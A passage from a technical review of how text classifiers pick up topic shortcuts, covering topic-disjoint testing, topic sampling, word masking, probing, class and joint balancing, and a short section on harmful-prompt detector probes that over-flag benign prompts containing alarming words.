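1. Run the trained classifier on the topic-disjoint test set and keep its predictions, with no retraining and no change of threshold.
2. Keep all the fake articles, of which there are about 1,310.
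3. Work out how many genuine articles would make the fake share 46.1% again. The formula is 1,310 × (1 − 0.461) / 0.461, or about 1,530.
4. Draw that many genuine articles at random, without replacement, from the roughly 9,700 available.
5. Compute F1 on this smaller set, repeat the draw 20 times and average the results.

With matching, F1 is 0.9427, which recovers most of the loss. Verma concludes that the changed proportions and a badly placed threshold explain most of the collapse. However, the changed proportions alone would have done little harm. If the linear model had kept its error rates from the random split, its F1 on a test set with 11.9% fake articles would still have been about 0.97. Verma's chronological split supports this calculation, since 11.3% of its test articles were fake and F1 was 0.9774. On the unseen topics, the classifier also mislabeled nearly ten times as large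 a share of genuine articles, and the scarcity of fake articles magnified the effect on F1.

Average precision summarizes precision over all possible thresholds, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it. It fell by 5.2 points for the linear model and 12.9 for DistilBERT. Average precision does depend on class proportions, although Verma treats it as if it doesn't. A random ranking, for example, has an average precision equal to the share of fake articles. ROC-AUC, the probability that a random fake article gets a higher score than a random genuine one, doesn't depend on class proportions. For the linear model, it fell by only 1.2 points, while balanced accuracy fell by about 4. The linear model did worse on the new topics, but how much worse depends heavily on the measure.

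DistilBERT's failure is much clearer. It labeled about 77% of the genuine world-news articles as fake. Its validation F1 of 0.9995 did not reveal this failure because the validation articles came from the training topics. Across five random seeds, F1 on the unseen topics averaged 0.26, and average precision was below the linear model's with every seed.

Verma takes DistilBERT's worse result as evidence that a more powerful model exploits the shortcut more efficiently. However, this result comes from only one model with one training recipe. DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits, which Verma had stripped from the linear model's text. Verma argues that the richer input favours DistilBERT and so can't explain its worse result. But punctuation is part of a publisher's house style, so it may have given DistilBERT another shortcut.

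The audit can't isolate the effect of topic, because topic and publisher coincide in the corpus. All the genuine articles come from one newswire and all the fake ones from other outlets. The subject labels also reflect sub-publications and time of collection, so Verma attributes the loss to several changes together. Still, the genuine articles come from the same newswire in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that had learned only its house style should have recognized the world news too. Some reliance on topic is therefore plausible, unless the newswire's sections differ in style.

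Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. Their ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and none did better than always answering "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT articles, so the difference in length may explain part of the poor performance.

The problem with thresholds also affects detectors of machine-written text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector on nine of the ten domains in a benchmark called MAGE and tested it on the tenth. Its ROC-AUC was high, but at a usable threshold it labeled most human-written text from unseen domains as machine-generated. It did so with high confidence, since 99.4% of its scores were within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Domains differ in source and genre as well as topic, so this is only indirect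 evidence about topic. Anyone who runs a topic-disjoint test should report the error rate in each class at the threshold the system will use, along with a ranking measure such as ROC-AUC.

### When unseen topics resemble the training topics

A test on new data can also be too easy, because the new data may contain the same shortcut. Štefánik and colleagues ranked question-answering models by their accuracy on outside data sets and, separately, by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to the question's words. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For one outside data set, TriviaQA, τ was 0.81, but for two others it was only 0.25 and 0.09, lower than the 0.70 for ordinary validation data. Models trained on the outside data sets often relied on the same shortcuts, so high accuracy there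 didn't show that a model had avoided them. Topic-disjoint tests can fail in a similar way, although the shortcuts in this study weren't topics.

*Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) uses the term "topic leakage" for cases where topics in the test data share information with training topics despite having different labels. For instance, training texts about restaurants and test texts about cooking share much of their vocabulary. The paper's experiments test authorship verification (deciding whether two texts have the same author) on fan fiction, where the topic is the original story. A random split could put "X-Men: Evolution" in the training data and "X-Men: The Movie" in the test data.

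The proposed remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), keeps only topics that differ from one another. It represents each document as an embedding and averages these into one vector per topic. It starts with the topic least similar, on average, to the others. It then calculates a leakage score for each remaining topic by multiplying the topic's mean similarity to those already chosen by its highest similarity to any one of them. It adds the topic with the lowest score and repeats this until it has the desired number of topics.

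The second factor guards against near-duplicates. A candidate with similarities of 0.2 and 0.9 to two chosen topics has a mean of 0.55 and a score of 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.50. A candidate with similarities of 0.6 and 0.6 has a higher mean but a score of 0.36. HITS ranks the second candidate higher because its score is lower.

One experiment compared a HITS sample of 70 topics with five random samples of 70, each split into ten parts with different topics. It included a "topic-fit" model, built by masking the most frequent words to leave mainly words about the content. If HITS reduces leakage, this model's score should fall most. Its overall score, an average of four measures, fell from 0.874 on the random samples to 0.852 on the HITS sample. The score of a compression-based model fell from 0.926 to 0.913, while that of a model based on short character sequences hardly changed (0.927 and 0.926).

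The differences are small, but they affected which model looked best. On the random samples, the compression model had the better average rank in two cases, the character model in two, and they tied in one. On the HITS sample, the character model was clearly ahead, with an average rank of 1.2 against 1.9. The HITS sample's rankings also agreed more closely across the ten parts, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.81 to 0.89 for the random samples.

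The paper suggests testing for topic shortcuts by comparing a model's scores on random and HITS samples, which seems premature. O2D2, a neural model that was not designed to depend on topic, lost 2.3 points, about as much as the topic-fit model, but its scores varied so much between splits that the loss wasn't statistically significant. The topic-fit model's score of 0.852 also suggests either that much leakage remained or that content words reveal an author's habits. The similarity of the closest training and test topics fell only from about 0.97 to 0.87.

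HITS also needs many labeled topics, since it discards most of them. The fan-fiction collection has about 4,000. With a smaller corpus, a developer can at least compare the topic vectors and keep topics with similar vectors on the same side of the split. The researchers tried a version of this by merging each unselected topic with its nearest selected one, and rankings were only slightly less stable (0.89 against 0.92).

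### Masking topical words and attributing predictions to words

A developer can also remove the words that reveal the topic. Masking them only in the test documents shows how much the trained classifier's predictions depend on them. Removing them before training shows whether a new classifier can do without them, but this is weaker evidence about the original classifier because the new one may learn to use substitutes. Wiegand and colleagues ran this second kind of experiment when they deleted 25 topical words from abuse data.

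Verma also deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights, along with the word pairs containing them, before training. This lowered F1 on the random split only from 0.9814 to 0.9263. The deleted words included "said", "video", "getty" and the names of weekdays, which mostly reflect how publishers write and format articles. The many words that remained still separated the publishers. If F1 falls only slightly after masking, the classifier may not have needed the masked words, and it may still be using the shortcut behind them.

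When a test removes topic information from a classifier's input, it helps to check that the information is gone. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* describes an experiment that restricted a classifier to 22 topic-neutral measures of style. Accuracy at recognizing the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, which was chance, while accuracy at recognizing the author fell only from 96% to 93%. Without the drop in topic accuracy, the high author accuracy could have meant that topic was still available through other features.

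Masking topic words only in the test documents may lower accuracy simply because the gaps make the text unlike the training data. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen words of similar frequency gives a baseline, and only the additional fall in accuracy from masking topic words is evidence that the classifier relies on topic. Some topic words are also legitimate evidence for the label, as "football" might be in a text classified as a match report, and masking them removes that evidence.

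Word attribution methods score each word's influence on a prediction without changing the document, so a developer can see whether topical words rank high. A linear classifier's learned weights supply these scores directly, but the scores for a neural network are estimates, and the choice of method matters. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested four popular methods on text classifiers by checking whether they reveal known lexical shortcuts. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior revealed the shortcuts better than the ones it had recommended. It is therefore best to try a method first on a classifier with a known shortcut, such as one trained on documents to which the developer has added a word that predicts the label.

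Even exact word attributions can obscure a classifier's reliance on topic, because topic is spread over many words. Suppose a linear classifier gives 20 football words a weight of 0.1 each and one insult a weight of 1, on the log-odds scale. The insult will rank first, and no football word will stand out. But in a document containing all 20, the football words together multiply the odds of an "abusive" label by e², about 7.4, while the insult multiplies them by only 2.7. Adding up the scores of a topic's words reveals this effect. The total shows only that the classifier responds to those words, and documents whose topic suggests the wrong label are needed to test whether this causes errors.

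### Finding topic inside the model

A neural classifier turns each document into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and computes the label from it. Researchers often examine the representation with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict some property of the document from it. If a probe can predict a document's topic with 95% accuracy, the representation contains information about topic, but the original classifier may not use that information to compute the label.

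In the simplest case, the representation has two numbers, s for style and t for topic, and the classifier's score is 2s + 0t. A probe can recover the topic perfectly from t, yet changing t has no effect on the score. Something like this is quite likely in practice, because pretrained language models represent what a text is about before any task-specific training.

In an experiment with synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a probe could recover a property from a trained model well above chance, even when the property was random noise unrelated to the task. The paper concludes that models encode properties incidentally, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't measure what a model relies on. The same argument applies to topic, although the paper studied linguistic properties.

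*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reviews earlier work on the question and describes two better procedures. One, from Hewitt and Liang (2019), checks the probe itself. They give each word type a random label, train a probe to predict these labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of a probe trained on the real property. A probe that does equally well on both tasks may just be good at memorizing.

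The other method, from Elazar and colleagues (2021), directly tests whether a model uses a property. They train a linear probe to predict the property, remove the direction the probe relied on from the representation, and repeat this until linear probes can no longer predict the property. The classifier then makes its predictions from what remains. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. If removing the property harms the predictions more than the control does, the model was using it. They found that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with the property's importance for the task.

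This test is less reliable when topic and class are strongly linked. In the class-balanced corpus of politics and sport, topic alone predicts the label 80% of the time, so a direction that separates the topics will also partly separate the classes. Removing that direction may remove legitimate evidence about the label, which would lower accuracy even for a classifier that did not use topic. Fitting the probes on the same number of documents from each topic-class cell reduces this overlap. Comparing aligned and conflicting documents also helps, because if the classifier relied on a topic shortcut, removing topic should lower its accuracy on aligned documents and raise it on conflicting ones.

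## What happens when only the class sizes are equalised

In theory, class balancing makes a classifier more likely to answer "positive" on every topic and leaves the odds ratio between topics unchanged. Real classifiers only approximate the odds, so experiments are needed to find out how far this holds. The experiment that comes closest to testing this varied the class sizes and the topics separately.

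### Wikipedia comments and tweets

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained BERT to detect toxic comments on the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Their corpus has 15,362 toxic comments and 144,324 normal ones, a ratio of roughly 1:10. They tested the classifier on 53,851 normal tweets and 37,521 offensive ones, which earlier researchers had labeled abusive, hateful, sexist or racist.

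They ran LDA with 20 topics on the comments and assigned each comment its most probable topic. Eleven topics were specific to Wikipedia, with top words such as "page", "edit" and "article". These topics cover 58% of the normal comments and 18% of the toxic ones, so the odds that a comment is toxic are about six times as high outside them as within them. Class balancing doesn't change that ratio. On a class-balanced sample, a rule that labels comments on Wikipedia topics normal and all others toxic would be right 70% of the time. It would be right on only 21% of the normal tweets, because the other 79% aren't on Wikipedia topics.

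Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko first varied the class sizes by keeping all the toxic comments and sampling different numbers of normal ones. Macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, was 0.899 on the tweets with the full corpus and 0.896 with equal classes. The balanced classifier found more of the offensive tweets, especially the hateful, sexist and racist ones, but it also mislabeled more of the normal ones.

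This is expected, because with 9.4 normal comments for every toxic one, balancing the classes should have about the same effect as keeping the original classifier and lowering its threshold from 50% to about 10%.

Macro F1 can hide a large shift of this kind. The classifier trained on the full corpus caught about 80% of the offensive tweets and mislabeled 4% of the normal ones. A classifier that caught 87% and mislabeled 9% would have almost the same macro F1 on this test set but would flag more than twice as many normal tweets. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko therefore recommend reporting accuracy for each class. The amount of data mattered much less in their experiments. When the classes were equal in size, training on 30,000 comments gave the same average accuracies as training on 10,000.

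They then fixed the classes at about 3,000 comments each and drew all the comments from one group of topics at a time. The three groups were the Wikipedia-specific topics, two general topics, and seven topics associated with profanity or with people who are often abused. The classifier trained on the Wikipedia-specific group caught more offensive tweets than the others but also labelled far more normal tweets as toxic. The same thing happened with 3,000 toxic comments and 27,000 normal ones. The other two groups gave results similar to each other.

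Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko argue that the classifier treated anything unlike the normal comments in the Wikipedia-specific group as toxic because those comments are overwhelmingly about Wikipedia. This is plausible, but the toxic comments in that training set also came from Wikipedia topics, so the classifier could not have separated the classes by the broad topic group, though it could have used finer topics within it. Only 0.4% of the comments in the topic headed by "page" and "wikipedia" are toxic, compared with about 3% for the eleven topics together. Some toxic comments may also have been assigned to a Wikipedia topic because of a few words, even though they consist mostly of insults. Equalising the class sizes did not remove these differences between the toxic and normal comments.

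Their most practical result comes from the full corpus, whose classes they left unequal. They removed the comments on Wikipedia-specific topics, either only the normal ones or all of them, and retrained the classifier. The table shows its accuracy on each class of tweet.

| Tweets | Full corpus | Without normal comments on Wikipedia topics | Without any comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
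| Abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing the normal comments on Wikipedia topics improved accuracy on every class of tweet. It also changed the class ratio from about 1:9 to 1:4, but changing the ratio alone had always improved one kind of accuracy at the expense of the other. The improvement in both is therefore good evidence that the skewed topics had reduced accuracy. However, the improvement is modest, and the paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison. Sexist tweets remained hard to detect, partly because the Wikipedia annotators were instead looking for comments rude or aggressive enough to drive people out of a discussion.

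Removing only normal comments left nearly 2,800 training comments on Wikipedia-specific topics, all of them toxic. A classifier that learned to associate those topics with toxicity would have done badly on the Wikipedia test set, which includes many normal comments on them. Yet macro F1 on that test set stayed at 0.89. A classifier therefore doesn't necessarily rely on topic, even when every training comment on some topics has the same label. Presumably the toxic comments contained insults that predicted the label well enough, so the classifier gained little from using the topic.

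The original classifier recognized 43% of the hateful tweets on Wikipedia-specific topics, compared with 62% to 65% of the other hateful tweets. It correctly classified 99% of the normal tweets on Wikipedia-specific topics and 95% to 97% of the other normal tweets. In both classes, it was less likely to label a tweet toxic if the tweet was on a Wikipedia-specific topic, as would be expected if it relied on topic. This evidence is tentative because a topic model trained on Wikipedia comments can assign topics to tweets only roughly.

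### Genre classifiers tested on a new topic

Roussinov and Sharoff trained all their classifiers on equal numbers of documents per genre, so class imbalance can't explain their results. Their corpus covers six genres: opinion articles, instructions, news reports, personal blogs, encyclopedia articles and product reviews. They scored each document on 25 topics, using a topic model trained on British web pages. For each topic, they built two training sets of the same size. The on-topic set contains the documents in each genre that score highest on the topic, and the off-topic set contains those that score lowest. They trained a classifier on each set and tested both on 300 other documents per genre that score high on the topic.

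The table gives F1 averaged over the topics. Its last column shows the effect of adding synthetic texts about the test topic to the off-topic set, a remedy described below.

| Model | Documents per genre | On-topic training | Off-topic training | Off-topic plus synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
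| BERT-large | 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| BERT-large | 100 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| BERT-large | 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

With 100 documents per genre, off-topic training lowered scores by almost 30 points. With 1,000, both models lost about 16 points, so adding more documents on other topics closed nearly half the gap without any change in class balance. The 16-point figure comes from the paper's table, where the two models together average 90.0 with on-topic training and 73.8 with off-topic training. The paper's text instead gives averages of 86.4 and 66.8, a loss of nearly 20 points.

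The loss also varied greatly by topic. RoBERTa-large, trained on 1,000 documents per genre, lost 2 points on geography (from 97.3 to 95.3) but 33 on politics (from 92.4 to 59.4) and 34 on software (from 96.0 to 62.3).

It is unclear how much of this loss is due to topic shortcuts. Each genre in the corpus favours certain topics. The news reports, for example, lean towards markets and politics, and the instructions towards nature and engineering. An off-topic training set leaves out one topic but keeps many of these differences, so a classifier could learn that engineering vocabulary indicates instructions. In an on-topic set, all six genres are about much the same thing, so a classifier has little chance to learn such a rule.

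But the on-topic classifier also has the advantage of having seen the vocabulary of the test topic. Separating these explanations would take a third training set, with no documents on the test topic but the same mix of other topics in every genre. If a classifier trained on that set did much better than the off-topic one, the difference would be due to the link between topic and genre. Roussinov and Sharoff did not run this comparison.

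The method of selecting documents may also widen the gap. The documents that score lowest on a topic are an extreme sample and may be less varied than an ordinary collection that lacks the topic. The highest-scoring documents, which are used for both the on-topic training set and the test set, may be unusually similar to each other.

Each genre also came from a single source. All the reviews are from Amazon, and all the instructions are from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Roussinov and Sharoff hid the most obvious giveaways by removing numbers and punctuation and using a 1,000-character window from a random position in each document, but a classifier could still have learned to recognize the source. This probably didn't cause the loss, because the sources were the same in training and testing, and it may even have made the loss smaller. But it makes the high on-topic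 scores harder to interpret. RoBERTa-large's 94.9 is close to the 93% that human raters achieved, but the raters may have been judging genre while the model relied partly on signs that a text came from Amazon.

Roussinov and Sharoff generated synthetic texts to supply the missing topic. For each genre, they trained a small language model, T5, on only the off-topic training documents to generate a document from ten keywords. They took keywords from documents on the test topic, without using those documents' genre labels, and generated a text in every genre from them. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of real and synthetic texts.

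Many of the synthetic texts were barely coherent. One, supposedly an encyclopedia article, described a performer as "the master of wits' composition". Adding them still raised F1 by 3 to 6 points, which at 1,000 documents per genre is a little under a fifth of the gap. F1 did not improve when the keywords came from randomly chosen off-topic documents or when the synthetic texts' genre labels were shuffled, so both the topic and the genre of the added texts mattered. The cause of the loss remains unclear because the synthetic texts both introduce the topic's vocabulary and weaken the link between topic and genre.

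The gains were also uneven. With 1,000 documents per genre, synthetic texts raised RoBERTa-large's F1 on software from 62.3 to 79.1 but lowered it on business from 93.8 to 88.5. F1 fell on eight of the 25 topics, and the classifier had already scored above 84 on six of those without the synthetic texts. It is therefore worth measuring the loss on a topic before trying to repair it.

### Large language models with examples in the prompt

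A large language model can classify texts from a few labeled examples in its prompt, without further training. Roussinov and Sharoff tried this with ChatGPT in spring 2023, giving it five examples of each of two genres. Its accuracy was 83% when the examples shared the topic of the test text and 42% when they didn't. ChatGPT also had to list criteria for telling the genres apart, and one was that the texts in one class were "about musicians and their careers". The trial was small, with 72 combinations of topic and genres.

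*Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024) followed this up with six models and 250 test texts per condition. The models again had to choose between two genres from a few examples, and each genre had the same number of test texts. With the basic prompt, the model had to state criteria that distinguished the examples and then apply them. A second prompt added that the classes were genres. A detailed prompt listed features to use, such as formality, tone, sentence structure and purpose, and prohibited using topic or text length. It required criteria that "should be applicable to the texts on ANY topic" and gave examples of topics to ignore, such as business and science.

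| Model | Off-topic examples, basic prompt | Off-topic examples, genre named | Off-topic examples, detailed prompt | On-topic examples, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72.0% | 77.2% | 78.4% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.6% | 81.6% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.8% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 64.4% | 65.6% | 66.0% | 75.6% |
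| GPT-3.5 | 60.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% | 71.2% |

Every model did worse with off-topic examples, and the detailed prompt recovered part of each model's loss. It recovered a third of the loss for GPT-4o and nearly three quarters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gains for the weaker models are so small that they could be due to chance, since one percentage point is only two or three texts.

The detailed prompt may have helped because it described the task better. Testing this would require using it with on-topic examples too, but the researchers report only the basic prompt for those. Their tests of shortened prompts on GPT-4o suggest that the description mattered. Removing the list of genre features lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 72.8%, and removing the definition of topical features lowered it to 74.4%. Telling the model what to look for therefore seems to have helped at least as much as telling it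 what to ignore, although these drops amount to only eight and four texts.

A second task in the same study gives further reason not to equate a loss of accuracy on new topics with a topic shortcut. The models had to distinguish human-written texts from texts that Claude 3 Sonnet had generated on the same topics, so topic didn't predict the label, except by chance in a small set of examples. Off-topic examples still lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.8% to 65.2%. The detailed prompt raised accuracy with off-topic examples to 85.2%, slightly higher than the basic prompt achieved with on-topic examples.

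Chance may be part of the explanation. Off-topic examples can be about many subjects, so a model asked to find differences between two small groups will probably find some differences in topic. On-topic examples have fewer such differences. The easiest precaution when writing such a prompt is to choose examples that cover the same topics in each class, and to read the criteria the model produces.

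As of late 2026, all six models are several generations old. Even among models of the same period, the loss in genre classification ranged from 9 to 22 points, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would lose. The comparison is easy to repeat on a new model, since it needs only two sets of examples and one test set.

### Comparing methods of class balancing

How the classes are balanced can matter as much as whether they are balanced. LaBonte and colleagues compared how downsampling, oversampling and loss weighting affect worst-group accuracy, mainly on one text dataset and two photo datasets. The text dataset was Civil Comments, where the label is toxicity and the cue is whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a gender, race or religion, so the text results concern identity terms rather than topic.

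In that collection, 58% of toxic comments mention an identity, compared with 38% of non-toxic ones. When LaBonte and colleagues trained BERT with oversampling or loss weighting, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on. Without careful tuning, these methods could do no better than training with no class balancing.

They think the cause is repetition. Civil Comments has almost eight non-toxic comments for each toxic one, so oversampling draws each toxic comment almost eight times as often as each non-toxic one. The smallest group is toxic comments that mention no identity, and a model that sees them so often can memorize them without learning what makes them toxic. Loss weighting has a similar effect. Stopping training early seems to prevent the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a suitable validation measure.

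Downsampling avoids this repetition, but it can remove documents that the classifier needs. Whether it does depends on where the rare cells are, as the two photograph collections show:

- In Waterbirds, the larger class is land birds, and only 184 of the 3,682 land birds appear against water. Downsampling to match the 1,113 water birds leaves about 56 of those 184, and worst-group accuracy suffers.
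- In CelebA, the larger class is people who aren't blond, and it contains nearly as many men as women. The rare cell is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Downsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy improves.

Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, who compared class balancing with group balancing, had earlier advised against downsampling the classes. The results on CelebA show that this advice is too general. A developer can see the danger of downsampling beforehand in a table of topic by class. In the corpus of politics and sport, downsampling keeps the smallest cell (positive documents about sport) intact, but it leaves few examples from which the classifier can learn that documents about politics can be negative.

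LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that downsamples the larger class part of the way, then oversamples the smaller class to make up the difference. On Civil Comments, the best version reduced the ratio to 3:1 before oversampling, so each toxic comment was drawn three times as often as a non-toxic one, rather than almost eight times. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, better than any of the three standard methods. The compromise also did best on Waterbirds, with 81.1%, but plain downsampling remained best on CelebA, with 74.1%.

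Choosing between the methods may not require labels for the cue. In all three collections, the method with the highest accuracy on its worse class also had the highest worst-group accuracy. This would help a developer who has no topic labels, but the evidence comes from only three collections, none of which involved topic.

LaBonte and colleagues also used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs whose classes were equal in size from the start. A third of all pairs are labeled as contradictions, but the share rises to 76% among pairs whose second sentence contains a negation. Negation is therefore a strong cue even though the classes are balanced. Larger versions of BERT had much better worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI than smaller ones. This suggests that a model's ability to learn better evidence affects how much it relies on a cue, even when the training data stay the same. The largest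 version had 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't establish what happens with today's models.

### Detectors of harmful prompts

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to catch harmful requests, but a harmless request can share words with a harmful one. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a popular kind of classifier, a probe that labels a language model's prompts harmful or benign. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of benign ones, taking at most 500 from each to make the class sizes more equal.

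The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets. To separate alarming words from harmful intent, Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes labeled 40% to 80% of them harmful. Roughly equal classes had therefore not stopped the probes from relying on trigger words, though this is evidence about individual words and not about topic.

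Another of their experiments suggests that phrasing mattered more than subject. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the harmful prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labeled 63% to 92% of the altered prompts harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the altered prompts, the probes correctly labeled 83% to 100% of them benign. If the probes had relied mainly on subject, replacing the harmful words should have been enough. However, the altered prompts were often unnatural because they had told GPT-4o to choose substitutes that resembled the original words, and this may have affected the probes.

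The same reliance on phrasing could explain why the probes missed many harmful prompts from other collections. When trained on one pair of sets, they caught at most 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and at most 43% of those in AdvBench. A simple classifier based on word counts also scored between 84% and 100% on the original sets, which shows that surface features were enough to separate the classes there.

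The language models themselves did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. They were right on at least 96% of the prompts in two harmful and two benign collections. This comparison didn't include XSTest or the altered prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models can separate trigger words from intent.

More recent probes do better on unfamiliar collections, at least by one measure. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on each of 13 collections after leaving that collection out of training. Their probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached a ROC-AUC of 0.81 on HarmBench, and 0.91 when they added a short instruction to classify the prompt. Wang and colleagues' probes on a version of the same model caught only 8% to 29% of HarmBench. The results aren't directly comparable, because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold and David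 and Fomin trained their probes on many more collections.

David and Fomin, both of Zenity, did not separate topic from intent, and they don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. An instruction to sort prompts into classes named only "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as one that named the classes "malicious" and "benign". They also report that classifiers in an earlier study by Fomin lost 8 to 16 points of AUC on unfamiliar collections, and that collection-specific shortcuts did not account for the loss.

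## Balancing topics within each class

Joint balancing removes the link between topic and class that class balancing leaves in place. A developer can do this by discarding documents, repeating them, weighting them or adding new ones. All of these methods need a topic label for every training document.

### Evening out the cells

In the corpus of politics and sport, joint downsampling leaves only 800 of the 10,000 documents. Oversampling instead repeats documents until every cell matches the largest one, which has 7,200. Each positive document about sport then appears 36 times, and the training set grows to 28,800 documents.

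Weighting keeps each document once. A common choice of weight is

w = P(topic) × P(class) / P(topic, class).

The numerator is the share of the corpus a cell would have if topic and class were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Sport makes up 74% of the corpus and positives 10%, so independence would give positive sport documents a share of 7.4%. Their actual share is 2%, so each gets a weight of 3.7. When every cell is weighted this way, positives make up 10% of the weight in both topics, and the odds ratio between topic and class is 1.

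These weights remove the link between topic and class, but negatives still outweigh positives by nine to one. To give all four cells equal weight, the numerator has to be 1/4 (in general, one divided by the number of cells).

| Cell | Documents | Kept by downsampling | Copies of each in oversampling | Weight for independence | Weight for equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, politics | 800 | 200 | 9 | 0.325 | 3.125 |
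| Positive, sport | 200 | 200 | 36 | 3.7 | 12.5 |
| Negative, politics | 1,800 | 200 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.39 |
| Negative, sport | 7,200 | 200 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.35 |

Both sets of weights make a classifier treat the two topics alike. In the earlier example of two documents whose other wording favours "positive" by three to one, class balancing gave the politics document a 92% probability of being positive and the sport document 43%. Weighting the cells equally gives both documents 75%. The independence weights give both 25%, because they keep positives rare.

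The independence weights also distort the corpus less. A standard rule of thumb estimates how many equally weighted documents would be as informative as a weighted sample by dividing the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. This gives about 8,300 documents for the independence weights, 2,300 for the equal-cell weights, and 800 for downsampling. However, the independence weights put 74% of the positive class's weight on 200 documents, so a few labeling errors among them could seriously harm the classifier.

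A developer who prefers downsampling can also keep more documents by equalising the topics within each class without equalising the class sizes. This keeps 200 positives and 1,800 negatives on each topic, or 4,000 documents in all, and the odds ratio is still 1. Discarding 750 of the 800 positive politics documents would also bring the odds ratio to 1 and keep 9,250 documents, but it would lose three quarters of the rare class.

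New documents help most in the smallest cell. With 600 more positive documents about sport, the smallest cells would have 800 documents each, and joint downsampling would keep 3,200 documents in total instead of 800.

### The cost in data

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) measured how much joint balancing reduced a classifier's performance at sorting 257,000 short biographies into 28 professions. They balanced the gender of the person described, so their results concern gender, not topic. The gender gap in the table is the difference between men and women in the share of biographies classified correctly, combined over the professions.

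| Training data | Documents | Accuracy | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| All cells equal, by downsampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |
| All cells equal, by weighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Genders equal within each profession, by downsampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Genders equal within each profession, by weighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |

The 28 professions and two genders form 56 cells, and downsampling them to equal size limits each to about 90 biographies, the size of the rarest. Weighting the cells equally lowered accuracy by 7.6 points without discarding any data, presumably because it gave rare professions as much influence as common ones. Downsampling to the same proportions lowered accuracy by another 8.6 points, which roughly measures the harm from losing data. Equalising the genders only within each profession avoided much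 of both losses. A corpus with dozens of topics would have the same problem, so it is usually better to keep the original class sizes unless there is a separate reason to change them.

Han and colleagues also used 100,000 tweets with the same skew as the class-balanced corpus of politics and sport. Half the tweets were happy and half sad, but 80% of the happy ones resembled African American English and 80% of the sad ones Standard American English. A classifier trained on them had a gap of 31.0 points between the dialects, despite the equal classes. Their balancing method reduced the gap to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. However, the formula they give for two classes balances the attribute in only one of them, so full joint balancing might have reduced the gap further.

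### Thin and empty cells

A cell may be nearly empty by chance, particularly when there are many topics. *Competency Problems* offered one test for this. *Neural Contrastive Clustering* (2022) uses another in a study of how often topics coincide with anger. It replaces the observed share of angry sentences in a topic with the lower end of a 95% Wilson confidence interval. If four of a topic's five sentences express anger, the lower end is about 30%. If 800 of 1,000 do, it is 77%. A developer can use these intervals to decide which topics need balancing, and can combine the smallest topics with related ones before calculating weights.

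When a real link between topic and class leaves only a handful of documents in a topic-class cell, giving them large weights or repeating them many times makes the model more likely to memorize them. Capping the weights reduces this risk but leaves some of the link in the training data.

An empty cell defeats all the methods that rely on existing documents. Downsampling would reduce every cell to zero, oversampling would have nothing to repeat, and the weight would have a zero in its denominator. There are three ways out, each with a drawback:

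- The developer can collect or generate documents for the cell. When collecting, it is important to search by topic and label everything the search returns, because searching with words typical of the missing class would create a new shortcut.
- Merging the topic with a broader one fills the cell on paper, but the link remains within the broader topic.
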